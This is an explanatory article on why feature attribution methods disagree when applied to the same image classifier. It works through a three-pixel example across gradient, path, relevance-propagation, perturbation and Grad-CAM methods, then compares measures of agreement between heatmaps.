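# Disagreement among feature attribution methods applied to the same image classifier

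## What does each attribution method compute, and when do two of them disagree?

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number for its importance to that output. In an image, the features may be single pixels, square patches, or superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels treated as one unit. The numbers can be displayed as a heatmap. Developers use heatmaps to look for faults in a classifier, such as reliance on the background instead of the object, and a physician might use one to find the part of a scan that led to a computer's diagnosis.

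Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often conflict. Two methods applied to the same prediction of the same classifier can rank the pixels in quite different orders, and usually nobody has an independent record of which pixels the classifier used. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same name in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

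### The classifier, the target score and the baseline

An image classifier uses pixel values to compute a score for each class on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention.

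An image classifier usually ends with a softmax, which converts the class scores into probabilities. Attribution methods mostly explain the target score, which is the predicted class's raw score, or logit, before the softmax. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score when they generated images that maximise a class. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give another reason to use it. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of the sum of two features, so it flattens out as it approaches 1. If one feature equals 100 and the other 0, the active feature receives a contribution of 0.5. If both equal 100, each receives only 0.25, because the output cannot rise above 1. A feature with value 100 contributes 100 to the raw sum in both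 cases.

Many methods also need a baseline, an image or fill value that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people assign blame in a similar way, by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a baseline with a score close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition. A blurred copy of the image and the dataset mean are common alternatives.

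A classifier with three pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the target score be

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.6\,x_3 .$$

The image (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and a black image scores 0. Pixels 1 and 2 are partly redundant: their sum is 1.4, but anything above 1 adds nothing. Some methods work through the units of a network one by one, so the wiring matters too. Here it is

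$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.6\,x_3 ,$$

with one hidden ReLU unit, whose value for this image is ReLU(−0.4) = 0. The case is not exotic. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-pixel version of the same unit to criticise gradients, and a two-input version opens the argument of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

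Common attribution methods fall into five families, according to what they compute: gradients at the image, gradients along a path, relevance passed back through the layers, the effects of altering the image, and maps from a late layer of the network. Other papers group them differently. For example, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) includes the path method with the gradient methods and adds a family for transformers that uses their attention weights.

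### Gradient methods

The plain gradient is how fast the target score changes when one pixel changes and all the others stay fixed:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

A forward pass computes the score, and a single backward pass then computes its derivatives with respect to all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near a given image, a network is roughly linear, and the gradient gives the weights. They took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. In the three-pixel network, a small change to pixel 1 or pixel 2 leaves the capped sum at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.6).

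On photographs, raw gradient heatmaps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and proposed averaging them:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) .$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, a convolutional network. They judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and found little change beyond 50 samples. On the three-pixel image, noise of 20 per cent sometimes pushes the sum of pixels 1 and 2 below the cap, so SmoothGrad gives about (0.08, 0.08, 0.6).

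The formula for this method varies between sources. Smilkov and colleagues average signed derivatives, while Sarpong and Commey take absolute values before averaging. A pixel whose derivative switches between positive and negative therefore gets a score near zero in the first version and a large score in the second.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

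The motive again comes from linear models, where a feature contributes exactly its weight times its value to the total. The three-pixel image gets (0, 0, 0.3). Smilkov and colleagues point out that, because of the multiplication, a pixel with value 0 always receives 0, so if black is 0, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The multiplication also copies edges of the photograph into the heatmap, which makes it look sharper whether or not the network relied on those edges.

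### Integrated Gradients, the path method

A gradient at the image itself misses any feature whose effect has levelled off. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program brightens the image from a black baseline in equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. The method satisfies completeness, which means the attributions sum to the target score for the image minus the target score for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient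 along the line from baseline to image gives the total change in score.

In the three-pixel case, the fading image has values 0.8α, 0.6α and 0.5α. Pixels 1 and 2 sum to 1.4α, which stays below the cap of 1 for the first 71.4 per cent of the way. Their derivative is 1 until then and 0 afterwards. Pixel 1 therefore receives 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.571, and pixel 2 receives 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.429. Pixel 3, whose derivative never changes, receives 0.3. The three attributions sum to 1.3.

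### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the target score and hands it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation requirement (each layer should carry the same total relevance) and not by one fixed algorithm, so several rules qualify. Under the basic rule, each unit k divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

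$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\, R_k , \qquad z_k = b_k + \sum_h a_h w_{hk} .$$

Here a is the output of a unit in the lower layer, w is the weight of a connection and b is the bias. The division becomes unstable when z is close to zero, so the epsilon rule replaces the denominator with z + ε·sign(z), where ε is a small positive number. This change causes some relevance to be lost at each step. Other rules include the alpha-beta rule in *EVO-LRP* (2025), which weights positive and negative contributions separately.

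For the three-pixel image, the output unit has z = 1.3, of which the bias contributes 1, pixel 3 contributes 0.3 and the hidden unit contributes 0. The basic rule splits the relevance of 1.3 in the same proportions, so the hidden unit has no relevance to pass to pixels 1 and 2. The result is (0, 0, 0.3), or (0, 0, 0.28) under the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1. Under the basic rule, the pixels' relevances sum to 1 less than the target score because the bias receives the rest. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes this effect in general terms: a bias in the denominator absorbs relevance. Bach and colleagues' first formula leaves the bias out, so pixel 3 would receive the entire 1.3.

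Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input when all units are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the denominators include the bias. When relevance passes through two successive layers, the middle unit's output appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input times the product of the weights along the active connections, which equals the input times the gradient. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same result for the epsilon rule, though the equality is exact only as ε approaches zero. Sarpong and Commey assert the equality only for networks without biases, which is the safer condition in practice because the equality then holds however a program treats biases.

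DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes a difference. The program runs the network twice, on the image and on the baseline, and notes how far each unit's value moved. For a ReLU unit with input z and output y, the method's Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of finite changes, the multiplier

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'} .$$

For weighted sums, the multiplier is the weight. Multipliers combine across layers by the chain rule, as derivatives do. A pixel's attribution is its change from the baseline times its overall multiplier. In the example, the hidden unit's input moves from 1 on the black image to −0.4, and its output moves from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is m = (−1)/(−1.4) = 0.714. The connections into and out of the unit each have weight −1, so the signs cancel and each pixel's overall multiplier is also 0.714. Pixel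 1 receives 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.571 and pixel 2 receives 0.429, the same as under Integrated Gradients.

### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. They alter the image, run the classifier again and compare scores. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one part of the image at a time:

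$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value}) .$$

Blacking out pixel 1 lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.9, blacking out pixel 2 lowers it to 1.1, and blacking out pixel 3 lowers it to 1.0, so the occlusion attributions are (0.4, 0.2, 0.3). The result also depends on patch size. A patch over pixels 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 1.0, more than the 0.6 total from blacking them out separately, because each pixel partly compensates for the other when only one is missing. If both pixels had been fully white, occlusion would have given each of them zero, a failure that Shrikumar and colleagues describe in the DeepLIFT paper. Ancona and colleagues show a photograph for which the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only with larger patches.

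LIME hides many features at once, in many random combinations. A mask z holds a 1 for each feature that stays visible and a 0 for each that the program replaces with the baseline. LIME scores a large number of masked images and fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\min_{\phi_0, \ldots, \phi_d} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i \Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi) .$$

The weight π(z) is larger for masked images that resemble the original, the penalty Ω keeps the formula simple, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. For images, the features are normally superpixels, because a regression over every pixel would need too many samples. With three pixels there are only eight masks, and LIME with equal weights and no penalty gives the attributions (0.6, 0.4, 0.3).

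KernelSHAP runs the same regression with a particular set of weights, in order to estimate Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are visible. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big] .$$

The Shapley value of feature i is the average rise in the score when feature i is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Pixel 1 adds 0.8 if it appears before pixel 2 and 0.4 if it appears after, an average of 0.6. Pixel 2 adds 0.6 if it appears before pixel 1 and 0.2 if it appears after, an average of 0.4. Pixel 3 always adds 0.3. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness.

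The exact calculation needs the score of every subset, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples masks, weights each one by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\, |z|\, (d - |z|)} ,$$

where |z| counts the visible features, and forces the formula to be exact for the full image and for the baseline. Fitted to all masks, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. Fitted to a sample, it returns an estimate.

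RISE needs no regression. It draws N random masks, each of which leaves any given feature visible with probability p, and credits a feature with the scores of the images in which it was visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N\,p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_{z^{(n)}})\, z_i^{(n)} .$$

With enough masks, this converges to the average score over the masks that leave feature i visible. For the three-pixel image and p = 0.5, the values converge to (1.05, 0.95, 0.9). The pixels rank in the same order as they do by Shapley value, but the scale is different. A pixel with no effect would still receive 0.75, the average score over all masks.

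### Grad-CAM and activation maps

A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Grad-CAM combines the maps of one layer, normally the last convolutional one, into a heatmap:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}} .$$

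Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the target score with respect to every cell of feature map A^k and averages it over the Z positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The heatmap is coarse and contains no negative evidence, and its values do not sum to the target score. For vision transformers, Nishankar and colleagues arrange the patch representations from the final block in a grid and treat them as feature maps. Grad-CAM does not apply to the three-pixel network, which has no layer of feature maps.

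### Three rankings from one function

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied |
| Gradient times input; basic relevance propagation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied |
| Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1, 3, 2 |
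| Exact Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Pixel 3 is the most important, the least important or the middle pixel, depending on the row. Every row is calculated correctly, but the formulas measure different quantities. Knowing the classifier's full formula does not settle which row to prefer. Sarpong and Commey call a similar two-feature case disagreement without error.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) groups methods by what they measure, and the pairs that share a row match its grouping. Gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient times input and relevance propagation split up the score relative to an implicit reference of zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT split up the difference from a baseline the user picks. Shapley-based methods, the remaining group, are meant to split up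 the difference from the average prediction.

Some of the agreement in the table is specific to the example, though. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, whereas Shapley values split it equally. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input, and Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, partly to fix this. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can also disagree. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, but failed to do so in networks that multiply the outputs of units together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness.

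### What counts as disagreement

Two methods disagree about a prediction when they give the features different rankings, different top features or different signs. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues based their formal measures on the same distinctions. A difference in size alone does not count. The gap between 0.571 and 0.6 for pixel 1 does not change the order, and a gradient has a different unit from the other rows, since it measures score per unit of brightness and they measure amounts of score. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a gradient and a contribution with a forecast of capital from two investments, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is always larger for the second investment, but if someone puts 100 into the first and 5 into the second, the contributions are 105 and 50, so the first ranks higher.

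Unlike disagreement between methods, instability occurs within a single method, which gives different heatmaps when the input, the random seed or a setting changes slightly. In the three-pixel network, the gradient for pixel 1 jumps from 1 to 0 as the sum of pixels 1 and 2 crosses the cap. Smilkov and colleagues found something similar in Inception v3. The derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly between two images that a person cannot tell apart, although the network's classification stayed correct all along the line between them. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE draw random masks, so their results also change with the seed.

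Changing a method's settings can alter its attributions as much as changing the random seed. Suppose LIME multiplies the weight of a mask by a factor δ for each hidden pixel. With δ = 1, all masks count equally and pixel 2 scores higher than pixel 3, 0.4 to 0.3. At δ = 1/3 the two pixels tie. Below that, pixel 3 scores higher, and as δ approaches zero the attributions approach those of occlusion. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, which studies flood detection in radar images, counts variation from a single method's settings as disagreement. It is useful to distinguish variation within a method from disagreement between methods, because more samples can remove a dependence on the seed but cannot make occlusion and exact Shapley values agree on the three-pixel image.

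Heatmaps can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with identical predictions across 24 datasets and found that their attributions could diverge substantially. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type but much less between models of different types, such as a tree-based and a linear model. The explanation procedure was the same for both models, so the disagreement may reflect real differences in the features they rely on.

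Two networks can compute the same function for every possible image but be wired differently. For non-negative pixels, min(1, x₁ + x₂) also equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). On a second network wired this way, relevance propagation without biases in the denominators gives the three-pixel image (0.571, 0.429, 0.3), whereas it gave (0, 0, 1.3) on the first. Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation and DeepLIFT because their attributions can differ between such networks. The gradient and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for both.

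The scores that researchers use to grade heatmaps can also disagree. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, graded 17 methods with 20 such scores and found that the scores often ranked the same method differently. On image data, the scores agreed with one another significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM). This disagreement is between scores for the same heatmaps, so it could remain even if two attribution methods ranked the pixels identically.

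## How is disagreement between two heatmaps measured?

On the three-pixel image, Integrated Gradients gave (0.571, 0.429, 0.3) and occlusion gave (0.4, 0.2, 0.3). Both methods rank pixel 1 first, but they rank pixels 2 and 3 in opposite orders. Researchers have about a dozen measures that reduce such a comparison to a single number, and they give different results even for this small pair. On a real heatmap with tens of thousands of pixels, the choice of measure can determine whether two methods seem to agree.

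### Top features and rankings

After interviewing data scientists about what they regard as a disagreement, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six measures. The formulas here follow the journal version of 2024. Four of the measures look only at the top-k features, normally the k features with the largest attributions by absolute value. Let T_A be the set of top-k features in heatmap A, r_A(i) the rank of feature i and s_A(i) its sign. Then

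$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_A \cap T_B : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_A \cap T_B : s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement, the strictest of the four, counts only the shared features that match in both rank and sign.

For k = 2, the top features are pixels 1 and 2 under Integrated Gradients and pixels 1 and 3 under occlusion. They share pixel 1, which is first and positive in both, so all four measures equal 0.5. For k = 3, every pixel belongs to both sets, so feature agreement and sign agreement rise to 1. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fall to 1/3 because only pixel 1 has the same rank in both. Krishna and colleagues also define weighted rank agreement, which gives a shared feature partial credit if its two ranks are close. For k = 3, it equals 0.78 for the same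 pair of heatmaps.

The other two measures cover a set of features that the user chooses, which in practice is often all of them. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \big(r_A(i) - r_B(i)\big)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)} ,$$

where d is the number of features and no two features tie. The rank differences in the example are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order:

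$$\text{pairwise rank agreement} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the same order}}{d(d-1)/2} .$$

The two methods rank pixels 1 and 2 in the same order, and likewise pixels 1 and 3, but they rank pixels 2 and 3 in opposite orders, so they agree on 2/3 of the pairs. Kendall's rank correlation, common in work on text, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, which here is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

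Rank correlations give a tiny difference between two unimportant features the same weight as a large difference between two important ones. Suppose one method gives five features the attributions (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and another gives them (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04). Most people would say the methods agree, yet the Spearman correlation is exactly 0. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a study of text classifiers, gives a real example of a sentence on which most methods highlight roughly the same words, but the average Kendall correlation between them is 0.01.

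This problem is worse for images because most pixels are background. If two heatmaps rank the same tenth of the pixels highest but order the pixels at random within that tenth and within the rest, their Spearman correlation is only about 0.27.

Another text study, *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), therefore recommends the Pearson correlation, which uses the attributions themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}} .$$

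This measure is 0.53 for the three-pixel pair and 0.998 for the five-feature pair. Its weakness is the reverse of Spearman's, because a few very large attributions can determine the result. We can infer almost nothing from the 0.998 about how the methods treat the other four features.

### Regions, distributions and pictures

Researchers who work with images often threshold both heatmaps and compare the regions that remain. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which studies classifiers before and after compression to lower numerical precision, keeps the top 20 per cent of pixels and computes the intersection over union. This is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The Dice coefficient, which appears in *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025), is twice the number of pixels in both regions divided by the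 sum of the two region sizes. For regions of equal size, Dice is the same as feature agreement, and intersection over union is lower unless the regions are identical or do not overlap. The top-2 sets in the example have a Dice coefficient of 0.5 and an intersection over union of 1/3.

Another approach treats each heatmap as a probability distribution over the pixels. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost when distribution Q stands in for distribution P:

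$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Dividing the two three-pixel heatmaps by their sums gives (0.44, 0.33, 0.23) and (0.44, 0.22, 0.33), which have a divergence of about 0.06 bits. The divergence becomes infinite if Q is zero at any pixel where P is not, so it heavily penalizes sparse heatmaps, as *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) points out. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which compares measures for programs that predict where people look in a picture, also found the divergence extremely sensitive to misses.

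Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Black Box*, use a different version. They scale each heatmap to lie between 0 and 1, read each pixel's value as the probability that the pixel is important, and average the divergence over all pixels. Because that average is asymmetric and unbounded, they replace it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each heatmap with the mean of the two, M:

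$$\mathrm{JSD}(X \,\|\, Y) = \tfrac12 D(X \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Y \,\|\, M) .$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling the three-pixel heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0.47, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is infinite, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.20.

Two heatmaps can have a low Jensen-Shannon divergence and still be only weakly correlated. On microscope images of wood, Nieradzik and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.05 between methods, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but the average Pearson correlation for the same heatmaps was only 0.17. This is probably because most pixels have low values in both heatmaps and add almost nothing to the average divergence. The choice of measure also changed which method best matched the regions that wood anatomists had marked. It was the plain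 gradient by Pearson correlation and Grad-CAM by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on picture quality. A program slides a small window over both heatmaps and compares the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_AB inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A \mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)} .$$

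The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Where both heatmaps are zero throughout a window, the formula gives exactly 1. Two sparse heatmaps that highlight different places can therefore score highly because they share an empty background. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used SSIM with a window five pixels wide, and also compared the heatmaps' shapes by correlating the edge directions in each block of 16 by 16 pixels.

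All these measures reduce the comparison to one number, which doesn't show where the heatmaps disagree. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) instead map the disagreement for classifiers that detect malaria in blood cells. They rescale both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, take the absolute difference at each pixel, and mark the pixels where this difference is more than one standard deviation above its mean. A second map marks agreement, meaning the pixels where each heatmap is more than one standard deviation above its own mean. The maps showed that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM disagreed over whole regions of a cell, while Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method disagreed in scattered specks.

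In the three-pixel case, the agreement map marks pixel 1. The methods swap pixels 2 and 3, but the disagreement map marks neither, because two large differences out of three raise the mean and standard deviation so much that neither pixel exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is half a standard deviation, the map marks both. Since the threshold depends on the differences, multiplying every difference by 100 would leave the map unchanged. The marked area therefore cannot show how large the disagreement is.

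### Chance levels and cut-offs

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated heatmaps would score. If two methods each choose k of d features at random, their feature agreement averages k/d, because each feature in the first set has a k/d chance of being in the second. This average is 0.1 for the top 10 per cent of pixels and 0.67 for two of three features. The 0.5 in the example is therefore below chance. It is also the lowest possible value, since any two pairs drawn from three pixels share at least one.

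| Measure | Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Average for random heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 0.5 | k/d |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0.5 | 1/d |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 0.5 | k/(2d), if signs are random |
| Signed rank agreement, top 2 | 0.5 | 1/(2d), if signs are random |
| Intersection over union, top 2 | 0.33 | about k/(2d − k) for large d |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.5 |
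| Kendall correlation | 0.33 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.53 | 0 |

Chance levels matter most when a study varies k. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares heatmaps from separately trained networks, reports the overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features. Over that range, the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

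Exact rank agreement is almost meaningless for pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a pixel ranked 3,127th in one heatmap must be ranked exactly 3,127th in the other to count. Suppose two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order, except that the lowest-ranked pixel in the first is the highest-ranked in the second. Every other pixel moves down one place, so rank agreement drops to 0, while feature agreement for the top 10 per cent and the Spearman correlation both stay above 0.999. Krishna and colleagues consider top-k measures unsuitable for single pixels in general. On photographs, they applied all six measures only to methods that score superpixels, and used rank correlation alone for methods that score pixels.

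They call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other five measures is below 0.75. These cut-offs are conventions that can classify the same pair of heatmaps differently and are not adjusted for chance agreement. The three-pixel pair counts as a non-trivial disagreement by pairwise rank agreement (0.67) but not by Spearman correlation (exactly 0.5). In one of their experiments, on records of criminal defendants with seven features, k was 5, so random choices would average a feature agreement of 0.71, just under the cut-off. For the top 10 per cent of pixels, a feature agreement of 0.5 would be five times the chance level but still count as disagreement.

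### Position, smoothness and noise

Most of these measures compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position. If one heatmap highlights only the fifth pixel in a row of ten and another highlights only the sixth, the highlighted regions do not overlap, and the Pearson correlation is −0.11. Moving the second highlight to the far end of the row would give the same scores. This insensitivity to distance affects gradient heatmaps in particular, because they often consist of thin lines and specks.

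Of the measures compared in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, only the earth mover's distance takes position into account. It is the least work needed to turn one heatmap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. A one-pixel shift therefore gives a value a tenth as large as a ten-pixel shift.

Blurring is the simpler remedy, but it raises the scores of any two heatmaps with nearby highlights. If each pixel in the row becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the highlights cover pixels 4 to 6 and 5 to 7, so they share two of their three pixels. Blurring alone has raised the Pearson correlation to 0.52. Some methods produce smooth heatmaps without added blurring. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that the resulting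 smoothness may be one reason why Grad-CAM heatmaps had higher Spearman correlations than LIME heatmaps.

Smoothness also makes high correlations more likely by accident. Adebayo and colleagues compared real gradient heatmaps with random noise on 50 photographs and found average similarities within 0.002 of zero on all four of their measures. Random noise is the right comparison for speckled heatmaps, since the Spearman correlation between two random orderings of 50,176 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.004. But two unrelated 7 by 7 grids enlarged to the same size still have only 49 independent values each, so the standard deviation of their correlation is about 0.14. Two methods that both give higher values to the middle of every picture would also correlate for that reason alone. Comparing one method's heatmap for one photograph with the other method's heatmap for a different photograph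 gives a stricter chance level.

Noise lowers the measured similarity between heatmaps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that when two heatmaps have no negative covariance, the expected SSIM (in absolute value) and the expected Spearman correlation are lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is with pure noise. If two methods find exactly the same underlying pattern but each adds independent noise with the same variance as the pattern, their Pearson correlation will be only about 0.5. A low score can therefore mean that the methods credit different pixels or merely that at least one of them is noisy. For methods that draw random samples, running each one twice with different seeds helps distinguish these cases. If a method barely correlates with itself, its low correlation with another method is little evidence that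 the two credit different pixels.

### Signs and scaling

Before comparing heatmaps, a researcher has to decide what to do with negative attributions. For example, the heatmaps (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) have a Spearman correlation of −1, the strongest possible disagreement, but taking absolute values makes them identical and the correlation becomes 1. Top-2 feature agreement, which uses absolute values, is also 1, while top-2 sign agreement is 0.

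The measured similarity of two heatmaps can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random ones, block by block starting from the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the correlation of absolute values stayed high for many blocks, which suggested that the heatmaps hardly depended on the learned weights. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Binder and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients passes this test only when the attributions keep their signs.

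Absolute values are reasonable for comparing which pixels matter at all, but they hide disagreement when one method counts a pixel as evidence for the class and another counts it as evidence against. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so comparing it with a signed method requires discarding or converting that method's negative values. It also leaves many pixels tied at zero, and if fewer than k pixels are positive, the program's tie-breaking rule determines which zero-valued pixels enter the top k. Correlation is undefined if either heatmap is zero everywhere.

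Measures that need probability distributions also require a decision about how to handle negative values. Clipping them to zero and rescaling to sum to 1 turns (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) into roughly (0.83, 0, 0.17), whereas taking absolute values gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the second pixel is either irrelevant or nearly as important as the first. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares heatmaps with records of where people looked, warns that this conversion determines which properties of the heatmap are kept in the comparison.

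Multiplying a heatmap by a positive constant does not affect rank or Pearson correlations, but it does affect SSIM and difference maps, so those need a common scale. Dividing by the largest absolute value is common and produces good pictures, but Binder and colleagues object that a single extreme pixel then sets the scale for all the others. They divide by the square root of the mean squared attribution instead. Dividing by a positive constant keeps zero, which means "no contribution", in place, while stretching a signed heatmap to run from 0 to 1 moves zero to a different value in each heatmap.

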